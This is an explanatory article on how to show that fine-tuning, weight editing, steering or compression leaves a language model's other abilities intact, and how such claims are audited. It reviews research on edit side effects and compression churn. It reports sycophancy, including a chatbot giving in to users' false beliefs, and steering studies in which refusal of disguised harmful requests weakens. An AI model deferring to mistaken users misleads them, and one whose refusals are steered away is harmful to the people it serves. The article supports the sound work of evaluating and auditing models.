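# How to show that changing an AI model leaves its other capabilities intact, and how altered models are audited

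## What does it mean to say that a changed model is otherwise intact?

Organisations that use AI models rarely leave them as the developer trained them. They train the models further on their own data, edit or steer them to correct a habit, remove knowledge they consider dangerous, or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. Afterwards, somebody usually claims that everything else still works. People keep relying on the functions that nobody meant to change, so it matters whether that claim is true and what evidence supports it.

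Suppose a company's customer-support assistant flatters people. A customer insists that the refund period is ninety days, and the assistant agrees, even though it correctly said thirty a moment earlier. Engineers alter the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives in less often. They run a few standard benchmarks, and the scores are within a point of the old ones. The company then announces that the assistant flatters less and is otherwise unchanged.

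The original model is the model before the change, and the altered model is the model after it, in the exact form customers will use. Less flattery is the target effect, and any other change in behaviour that the modification causes is a side effect. The company has essentially announced that there are no side effects.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, performed nearly this operation on two openly released models. Sycophancy is a model's excessive deference to its user, here to the user's mistaken beliefs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, they estimated how much each weight contributed to this deference, spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set a thousand of the rest to zero. On fresh questions, the altered model gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its general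 ability barely changed. The average loss over twelve tasks, from reading comprehension to writing Python functions, works out at about 0.4 points, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, rose by 0.7 points.

They then tested whether the model would accept corrections from a reliable source, which none of the twelve tasks covered. They took questions that the model got wrong by itself and added the right answer to the prompt, attributing it to a source such as a textbook or a domain expert. This shifted the original model toward the right answer by 6.14 on a log-odds scale, but the altered model by only 2.86. The edit had made the model harder to correct, regardless of who corrected it. A support assistant with the same defect might keep giving a wrong answer about refunds even when its prompt includes the company's refund policy.

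Training a model to resist unsupported pushback can also make it resist good evidence, but does not always do so. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model to stand firm when a user pushes back without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the training cut yielding to unsupported pushback by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut the model's acceptance of a genuine reference note by 53.7 points. On a dataset of questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both behaviours. The method alone therefore does not determine whether useful updating survives, so this has to be measured.

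### Weights, activations and the ways of changing them

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. In its basic step, a layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of stored numbers and adds a second stored list. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as h′ = Wh + b. The stored numbers W and b are the weights (b is also called the bias). Training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers h are the activations, which the model computes afresh for every input.

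The effect of changing a weight depends on the activation it multiplies. Suppose a unit has weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 0, and receives activations of 2 and 1. Its output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Setting the first weight to zero changes the output to −1. If the activations had been 0 and 1, the same edit would have changed nothing, because the first weight would have been multiplied by zero. Adding 1 to the bias, by contrast, raises the output by 1 for any input.

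Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, so that W becomes W + ΔW and b becomes b + Δb. It can change every weight in the model or only those in a few layers. A variant that needs fewer computing resources trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights frozen. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter is the product of two thin tables, BA, which the model adds to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds about 65,000.

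In a direct weight edit, an engineer works out which weights support a behaviour and overwrites them without further training. Shapira and colleagues did this by setting a thousand weights to zero.

Weight steering adds a direction in weight space to a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) subtracts the weights of a pre-trained model from those of its fine-tuned copy, scales the difference, and adds it to a model's weights or subtracts it from them. The direction can also come from two fine-tuned copies. The support company could train one copy to flatter and another to be frank, subtract the first copy's weights from the second's, and add the result to its assistant's weights.

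Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is answering, without changing the stored weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) divides it into three steps: choosing a concept, computing the direction in activation space that captures it, and adding that direction to the activations at chosen layers. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing its bias, b, which is why Xu and colleagues treat steering as a special case of a weight update. In practice, however, the steering vector can be stored in the software that runs the model, in which case the original and altered models give different answers even though their weight files are identical, byte for byte.

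Unlearning is a goal more than a technique. Engineers want the model to lose a skill or a body of knowledge, and they may use any of the methods above. Since that loss is intended, "otherwise intact" refers to the related skills that the model should keep.

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a formula in which the merged model is the shared pre-trained model plus the scaled weight changes from each fine-tuning.

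Unlike all of these, compression is not meant to change behaviour. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole layers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as a drop-in replacement for the original, so any change that users notice counts against the compressed model.

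### Four claims in one phrase

"Otherwise intact" can mean at least four different things, and a ten-question test is enough to distinguish three of them. Suppose questions 1 to 4 are about billing and questions 5 to 10 are about technical faults.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
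| Altered model | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 7 |

The weakest claim is that the average score is about the same. Here the net change, the difference between the two averages, is zero, so a company that looked only at this figure would report no loss.

A stronger claim is that no named slice has lost more than a set margin. A slice is a part of the test data that is scored separately, such as one task, language or user group. The margin is the largest loss declared acceptable before testing. In the table, the billing slice drops from four out of four to two out of four, but a gain on technical faults hides the drop.

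Real edits can also damage some capabilities much more than others. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports a constant edit to the activations of three models, meant to reduce sycophancy. The models kept 92 to 99% of their original MMLU score but only 65 to 75% of their score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. An edit can also reduce accuracy more for some users than for others. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models toward a warmer tone. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K held up except for the smallest model's MMLU score.

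Whether a changed model counts as intact then depends on who chooses its protected functions, which are the capabilities and safety behaviours named in advance as ones that must survive. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set loss limits of 1, 3 and 5 points on protected benchmarks and found that steering within those limits could still degrade capabilities the benchmarks didn't cover. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), people usually check for side effects only after steering, and only on a few hand-picked metrics.

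A still stronger claim is that the individual answers are the same. In the table, four answers out of ten changed between right and wrong. That share, 40%, is called the churn, and it can be large even when the net change in accuracy is zero. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline, each on a single task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

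Dutta and colleagues have a convincing explanation for this balance of losses and gains. Compression shifts the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, and its answer changes when the top two options had similar probabilities. Those two probabilities are closer, on average, on questions the model originally got wrong. When they compressed one 70-billion-weight model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Many of the changed incorrect answers became correct, which made up for the losses.

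Churn misses some changes in a model's answers. If both models miss question 10 but give different wrong answers, the customer gets different advice but churn does not change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), on the compression of a small decision model, uses a stricter count, in which any change of the top option is a flip. It also includes a control that should be routine, which is to rerun the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders to count the flips that occur without compression.

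The edit to the support assistant was meant to change some of its answers, so identical answers everywhere would mean that the edit had failed. The company can sensibly claim that answers are unchanged only for questions that the intended effect should not reach. A firm that only quantizes its model does not mean to change any answers, so it has no such reason to limit the claim.

The last claim is that a property holds for every input in a region, including untested ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) define such a claim as a condition on one of the model's outputs, which must either stay above zero throughout the region or never rise above zero there. They have proved claims of this form only for small networks so far.

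This claim has the broadest coverage, but it does not imply the others. Identical answers on a test guarantee the same average score and the same score on each slice of that test. But a proof that the assistant never reveals a card number, for example, would not show whether it can still explain an invoice.

### Who makes the claim, and what they can see

The developer that trained the original model has the most evidence about it: the weights, activations, training data, earlier test results and often records of use. Developers still miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation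 in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began returning to the earlier version three days later. It had not proactively announced the change because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

In engineering, a downstream modifier is anyone other than the original developer who changes a released model, though legal definitions may differ. If the developer has published the weights, the modifier can inspect and edit them but usually lacks the training data and the developer's internal tests. If the weights are closed, the modifier may see even less but may still be able to change the model. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release.

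The deployer puts the altered model to use and is responsible for that use. Many deployers see only the model's answers. Shapira and colleagues had the same limited access to four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They could measure how often these models deferred to users, but they needed direct access to search for the weights responsible, so they limited that search to two open models. A deployer does know its own customers, so it has a better idea than the developer of which slices matter. In the support case, one company may well be both modifier and deployer, and in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

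### Test, certificate, audit

A test runs the model on chosen inputs and scores the outputs by a rule. The result is specific to those inputs and that rule. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model and its output stayed the same.

A certificate is a claim about the altered model that comes with an explicit guarantee. The guarantee may be statistical. For example, it might say that accuracy on billing questions is within two points of the original model's, with a known risk of error, for questions from the same stream as the test questions. It may also be a proof that covers every input in a region, as with Uddin and colleagues. Reporting a benchmark score and calling the change "negligible" provides neither kind of guarantee.

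An audit is an examination of a claim and its evidence by someone who did not make the claim. The auditor of the support assistant would want to know which slices the company named, what margin it declared and when, and whether the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor may run new tests but does not have to. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, drawn from research papers on compression methods, the official descriptions that accompany released models, and vendors' documentation. None of the claims stated a numerical margin in advance or came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it relied on, and five reported too little for any numerical assessment. Singh did not call any of the claims false, because the audit examined the evidence offered for them and not the models themselves.

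## Why does changing weights for one purpose affect other functions?

A language model uses shared weights for its different functions. Whether the support assistant is explaining an invoice, diagnosing a router or declining to read out a card number, the text passes through the same stack of matrices. An engineer who edits one of those matrices changes part of the computation behind all three functions. How much each function changes depends largely on the direction of the edit, which calculus can make precise.

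Let f be any number computed from the model's output, such as the log-odds of "thirty days" over "ninety days" when a customer asks about refunds. The gradient of f, written ∇f, lists how fast f rises as each weight in W increases. If an engineer adds a small change D to the weights, then

f(W + D) ≈ f(W) + ⟨∇f, D⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of ∇f and D and adding up the products. Take a model with two weights and a gradient of (2, −1). A change of (0.1, 0.1) raises f by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A change of (0.1, 0.2) leaves f where it was, because the two products cancel. The gradient and the change are then orthogonal. A function escapes a change "to first order", meaning apart from terms that shrink with the square of D, only if its gradient is orthogonal to D.

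The engineer chooses the weight change D for its effect on the target, which does not make D orthogonal to the gradients of other functions. A random change is usually nearly orthogonal to them. In a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a change aligned with ∇f, the gradient of another function f, affects f about 4,096 times as much as a typical random change of the same overall size. But edits are not random, and they act on directions that the model already uses.

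### How a single edit leaks

When a single fact in a model is edited, we can calculate the side effects on other functions exactly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect ran through the layer's feed-forward block, a pair of matrices that processes each token separately.

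Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second of those matrices, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the list of activations that reaches W when the model has just read "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random openings. For this key, W returns the value Wk. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME searches for a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that it returns v for k.

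Many other keys depend on the same W. If the columns of a table K are these keys and the columns of V are their values, then C = KKᵀ is the key covariance (uncentred, and up to a scale factor), which measures how heavily the keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. ROME then finds the change D that minimises the squared error on the old pairs, ‖(W + D)K − V‖², subject to (W + D)k = v.

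If W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix could, the extra error is ‖DK‖², which equals the trace of DCDᵀ. Minimising this under the condition Dk = v − Wk gives DC = λkᵀ for some vector λ, so D = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by k fixes λ as (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. Now feed in another key q, one that nobody meant to touch:

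W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The output for q moves in the same direction as the output for k, scaled by the fraction on the right. If C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and q = (0.1, 0.995), the fraction is 0.1, so the output for q changes by a tenth as much as the output for k. If q is the key for another Seattle landmark, its output shifts a tenth of the way toward Paris. The model may well still answer "Seattle", because later layers turn the output into a word and "Seattle" may score much higher than "Paris". If "Seattle" scored only slightly higher before the edit, the answer changes to "Paris".

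The covariance term reduces leaks onto common keys but can increase them onto rare ones. Suppose ordinary text weights the second direction a hundred times as heavily as the first, so that C has diagonal entries 1 and 100, and let k = (0.6, 0.8).

| Key that nobody meant to change | Leak with C = identity | Leak with C = diag(1, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the sample, (0, 1) | 80% | 2% |
| Rare in the sample, (1, 0) | 60% | 164% |

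The rare key moves further than the key the engineer meant to edit. A low average leak is little reassurance to a company whose customers write in a language that hardly appears in the Wikipedia sample, or ask about products missing from it.

### Protecting a sample of keys

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, stores many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise between the error on the new facts and the error on the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *AlphaEdit* that this compromise favours the new facts, and proposed restricting the change so that it does not affect the old ones. They collect the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, find the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and use a matrix P to project the change D onto those directions. If the projection is exact, DPK₀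 = 0 and therefore (W + DP)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited matrix gives the same output as the original W for every sampled key. The directions that satisfy this condition form the null space of K₀.

In the two-dimensional example, let q = (0.1, 0.995) be the only sampled key. The only direction that leaves q unaffected is (0.995, −0.1). An edit projected onto this direction can still store the new value for k = (1, 0), and the leak onto q drops from 10% to zero. However, the leak onto the unsampled key (0, 1), which was zero under ROME's edit, becomes about −10%. If the sample had also included (0, 1), the two keys would have spanned the plane, and no edit could have left both unaffected.

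In real matrices, a hundred thousand keys share a space with far fewer dimensions, so hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the sampled keys use it, is no more than 0.01. So the guarantee is only approximate for the sampled keys, and it doesn't cover keys that use directions missing from the sample.

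AlphaEdit's own results fit this reading. The researchers made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. They also tested the model on neighbouring facts, where it should still prefer the true answer to the inserted one. It did so 89.5% of the time before editing and 67.9% afterwards. With MEMIT, the figure after editing was 51.6%, so the projection helped a good deal, but neighbouring facts were still affected. On six general language tasks, the model kept its original scores through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

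### Many edits

Small side effects add up over many edits. Suppose each edit also shifts the output for some other key q by 1% of the change it was meant to make. After a thousand edits, if the shifts point in random directions, the output for q will have moved by about a third of one intended change, because the total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. If the shifts all point the same way, it will have moved by ten times one intended change.

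Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how damage accumulates over successive edits. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact statements and used ROME to insert them one at a time into GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-weight GPT-J. New edits kept succeeding almost every time, while the model's recall of neighbouring facts and earlier edits slowly degraded. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost nearly all the earlier edits, could not take new ones and failed at ordinary tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits before this happened.

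ROME's collapse came from a bug in its code. Gupta and colleagues found that single "disabling" edits triggered the collapse, and that such an edit also wrecked a fresh model. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the problem to the original code, and a corrected version made 5,000 edits to GPT-J without a collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) likewise stabilised the method by using the averaged key consistently during editing. ROME divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive when both k's are the same key. If the code uses two different versions of the key, the product can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change enormous. The bug does not explain MEMIT's collapse, which Gupta and colleagues could not trace to any single edit.

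Newer work has changed the estimate of how many edits a model can take before it degrades, but hasn't settled the number. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the published editing scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, Llama-3 8B favored the inserted answer over the old one only 49% of the time, roughly chance. Its MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, also dropped sharply after about 5,000. On two newer architectures, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, AlphaEdit barely worked even at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also saw edited models produce incoherent text at 2,000 edits, and could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the released code caused it.

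*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the drift by bounding how large the edited weights can become after t edits. The bound assumes that the keys and the required corrections stay within fixed limits and that the keys are varied enough. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the bound grows in proportion to t. If each edit also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, it grows with the logarithm of t. If the engineer solves for all the edits together, starting from the original weights, it does not keep growing. In a test on Llama-3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 successive edits, while a joint solution for 10,000 edits still worked.

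Liu and colleagues also derive an update rule that keeps a running total of all the keys so far and, apart from rounding errors, gives the joint solution after every new edit. In practice, a company that corrects its assistant every week should keep the original model and a record of every edit, rather than stack each week's change on the last.

Limiting the size of the weights does not protect any particular function, though, because the direction of the changes also matters. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link general ability to the dominant singular directions of the original matrices, the input directions that a matrix amplifies most. Repeated edits disrupt these directions, and the disruption closely tracks the collapse of general ability. Their method, REVIVE, protects these directions, and they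 report that it substantially preserves general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

### Damage that an accuracy score misses

The clearest evidence that size is the wrong measure comes from Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and then tested whether it still accepted correct passages and rejected incorrect ones. The test covered 174 facts that no edit had touched. Each prompt included a passage, correct or incorrect, that either agreed with the model's own answer or contradicted it.

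Anand scored this with the area under the risk-coverage curve. A system first answers only the questions it is most confident about, then gradually answers the rest, and the area is its average error rate along the way. A higher figure means that the system's confidence has become a worse predictor of whether it is right.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity (lower is better) | Rise in risk-coverage area |
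|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautiously tuned LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places, but harmed the model's judgement of evidence about twenty times as much as random noise of the same size. The first-order account roughly predicts this gap, since a random change to the weights is nearly orthogonal to almost any given direction. Anand also gave the models retrieved documents in a stress test, where every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT.

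The LoRA result is weaker evidence than the matching MMLU scores suggest, because perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled. Random noise that raised perplexity almost as much increased the risk-coverage area by 0.088, so general damage could account for much of the harm. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because perplexity hardly changed. The study is also a single-author preprint, and on a second model, Mistral-7B, the size of the LoRA effect varied threefold when only the order of the edits changed. Still, the pattern resembles what Shapira and colleagues saw in their sycophancy edit, which preserved the model's benchmark scores but made it harder to correct.

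Anand also reports that three of the five combinations of model and editing method, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while the edits had a perfect success rate. Given this result and the tests by Liu and colleagues (2,000 edits) and Suresh and Hariharan (5,000 edits), it is hard to name a number of edits that is safe in general.

The same experiments show where the first-order account fails. MEMIT had changed five matrices, and Anand applied each change separately to a fresh model. If only first-order terms mattered, the separate effects would add up to the joint effect. The separate changes narrowed the spread of the model's preferences between memory and passage by a total of about 3%, but applying them together narrowed it by 38%, a problem that an engineer testing one layer at a time would have missed.

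### Adapters and steering are weight changes too

All of this also applies beyond fact editing. In a July 2026 ACL conference paper, Xu and colleagues express fine-tuning, adapters and activation steering as one operation with an adjustable strength m. The methods differ in what they add to the output of a layer that receives activations h.

| Method | Added to the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | m(ΔWh + Δb) |
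| LoRA adapter | mBAh |
| Steering vector | mΔb |

The steering vector is the smallest of the three, at 4,096 numbers for a layer 4,096 wide, and the least selective. A rank-one edit affects another key only to the extent that the two keys overlap, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount for every input. Whether steering harms a function depends on how the later layers respond to that addition. Removing a direction from the activations works differently, and the section on proofs gives an exact result that distinguishes it from steering.

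Xu and colleagues split the outcome into preference and utility. Preference is the model's leaning toward the target concept, and utility is its ability to produce a coherent answer that fits the task. For a prompt asking for a restaurant review, they compare the probabilities of a favourable answer and a matching unfavourable one. In a made-up example, these are 6% and 2%. Preference is the log of their ratio, ln(6/2) = 1.10. Utility is their sum, 8%, or −2.44 in log-odds. If steering changes the probabilities to 4.5% and 0.5%, preference rises to 2.20 while utility falls to −2.94. The model now leans further toward praise, but it is also more likely to write something that is not a usable review.

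They varied m on two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and saw similar curves for every method. Preference rises roughly linearly while m is small, then levels off. Utility generally peaks near m = 0 and declines on both sides. They propose that training confines activations to a limited region that the later layers can process reliably, and that a strong push moves activations out of it. Curves derived from this idea fit the data closely, with R² typically above 0.97 for utility. But the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters, so the close fit is only modest support for the explanation.

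Because utility peaks at m = 0, its slope there is zero. The steering direction is therefore roughly orthogonal to the gradient of utility, so light steering barely reduces utility, and the losses come from higher-order terms. This may be why light steering so often appears harmless. But utility here means only that the model still writes a sensible answer to the prompt. It does not cover arithmetic, refusals or the use of a reference document, and the analysis does not show that the steering direction is orthogonal to those functions too. The next section covers how much they have changed in practice.

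### Small and low-rank changes

To first order, a weight change D can move a function f by at most the size of ∇f times the size of D. A small D therefore limits the effect on f, but calculating that limit requires knowing how large ∇f is. Developers often defend a modification by pointing out that it is small or low-rank, but a statement such as "We changed 0.1% of the weights" doesn't give the size of ∇f.

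Low rank gives other functions weaker protection. A rank-8 adapter on a 4,096-wide layer ignores any activation orthogonal to its eight input directions, and an activation in a random direction would have only about 4% of its length along them. But training fits those directions to activations the model actually produces, so the overlap with other functions could be far larger. ROME's disabling edits were rank one, and a single one was enough to ruin a model.

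A developer with access to the weights can do better than either defence. Before release, it can compute ⟨∇f, D⟩ for the whole change D and each protected function that it can express as a smooth score f. This takes one gradient calculation per function. Functions with a large product are good candidates to test first, but those with a product near zero still need testing, because Anand's five matrices did most of their damage in combination.

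## How large are the side effects that have been measured?

The most systematic measurements so far come from activation steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, from August 2026, covers 67 behaviours of an AI assistant, from empathy and conciseness to refusing harmful requests. It records how steering toward one changes the others in the open models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

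The researchers arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. To fill one row, they had the model answer 96 prompts at five steering strengths, four times per strength. A second language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each measured behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to the 20 scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes across prompts. If steering toward initiative raises the empathy score from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the entry for that pair is +0.4 over the whole range. A full matrix requires 67 × 96 × 20, or about 129,000, answers per model and more than eight million scores.

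Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours reliably changed when steered. Among these, 33 to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering in random directions, even at several times the normal strength, changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points, so a blank entry in the matrix doesn't prove that two behaviours are independent.

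Many of these side effects follow a single pattern, in which steering makes the model either more elaborate or more terse. A model steered toward initiative, for instance, also explains more and gives more examples. This pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. About half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed it, though, and longer answers accounted for at most 19% of them.

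### Can engineers predict side effects before they steer?

Cosine similarity, which engineers often use to check for side effects, predicted them poorly. Engineers compute the cosine of the angle between the direction they plan to add and the direction for a behaviour they want to protect, such as refusal. The cosine is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal, and they treat a value near 0 as reassuring. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

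One reason is that side effects are asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, so it cannot predict both effects in such a pair correctly. To first order, the side effect depends on the protected function's gradient, which may differ from the direction engineers would use to steer that function.

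The researchers' own forecast takes this into account. They use 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers per model, generated without steering, to learn a linear map T that predicts activations a few layers later from activations at the layer where the steering vector enters. From the same answers they learn a probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, which is a list of numbers used to estimate the judge's score from those later activations. For a steering direction vᵢ, the forecast is the dot product ⟨Tvᵢ, rⱼ⟩. Suppose T turns a steering direction into (0.8, 0.6), and the probe for refusal is (−1, 0.5). The forecast is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the steering should make the model refuse less.

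For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was worse at ranking side effects. For newly steered behaviours, the correlation between the predicted and measured order was 0.35 to 0.39, although the measurements were reliable enough to allow 0.83 or more.

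A company that plans to steer its support assistant could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first and which steering directions to drop early. It would still need to run the tests, because the forecast gives no calibrated effect size, so it cannot show that a loss stays within a margin, and it gets the sign wrong for between a fifth and a third of the effects it flags. The forecast also requires access to the model's activations and a probe that can recognise the behaviour. The main evaluation covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model with reliable probes.

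The scores in the matrix come from a language model judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers very similarly, but both could be wrong. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the researcher's and judge's rankings met the study's standard of agreement for only four. The 67 behaviours also describe how an assistant answers, so a high score for thoroughness does not show whether its arithmetic is correct.

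### Losses that a general benchmark misses

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested a common use of steering, which is to stop a model from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. They applied five steering methods to four open models with two to eight billion weights. They then checked the models' general ability and whether they still refused plainly harmful requests, both when stated directly and when disguised by adversarial wording.

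The table gives their results for partial orthogonalization, which removes the direction for mistaken refusals. To protect the model's safety, the method first makes this direction orthogonal to the direction for justified refusals. The safety scores are out of 100 and come from a classifier that looks for harmful content in the answers.

| Change after steering, in points | Harmless questions answered | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
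|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 (from 55) |
| Qwen 7B | +7 | −2 | +5 | −12 (from 60) |
| Llama 3B | +28 | +2 | +1 | −9 (from 92) |
| Gemma 2B | +9 | 0 | +4 | −10 (from 60) |

MMLU could not have revealed the damage in the last column, because a model can answer its questions about facts and reasoning without recognising a harmful request. The plain refusal test measures that ability, but only in easy cases. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised harmful requests lie much closer to those for harmless ones, so a change that pushes the model to answer harmless requests tends to push it to answer the disguised ones too. The unsteered Llama 8B scored 97 on plain requests and 55 on adversarial ones, so steering could probably weaken its tendency to refuse a good deal before its answers to plain requests changed, but only slightly before its answers to adversarial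 ones did.

The claim that general ability survived is also weaker than it appears, because each general test used only 500 questions. On Llama 8B, two of the other methods lowered MMLU by seven and eight points, yet neither drop was statistically significant. The safety losses were more consistent, since every method lowered the adversarial score on every model.

Steering a model to refuse more has the opposite side effect. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered, then steered the model to refuse them. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless requests that shared its key words or structure. For instance, a question about the history of arms control may share key words with a request for help building a weapon.

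One of their four methods, conditional activation steering, adds a refusal vector only when the model's activations resemble those for harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the refusal rate on the harmful requests and their variants from 31.2% to 81.5%. The MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. On Gemma-3-4B, the MMLU score fell by 0.52 points and the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 22.0 points.

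Another method, AlphaSteer, projects its change onto directions that a sample of harmless prompts barely uses, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. After the change, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbours, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 73.8%. Most of Llama's loss was on prompts that shared the harmful request's structure but not its words. The sample may have contained few prompts of that kind.

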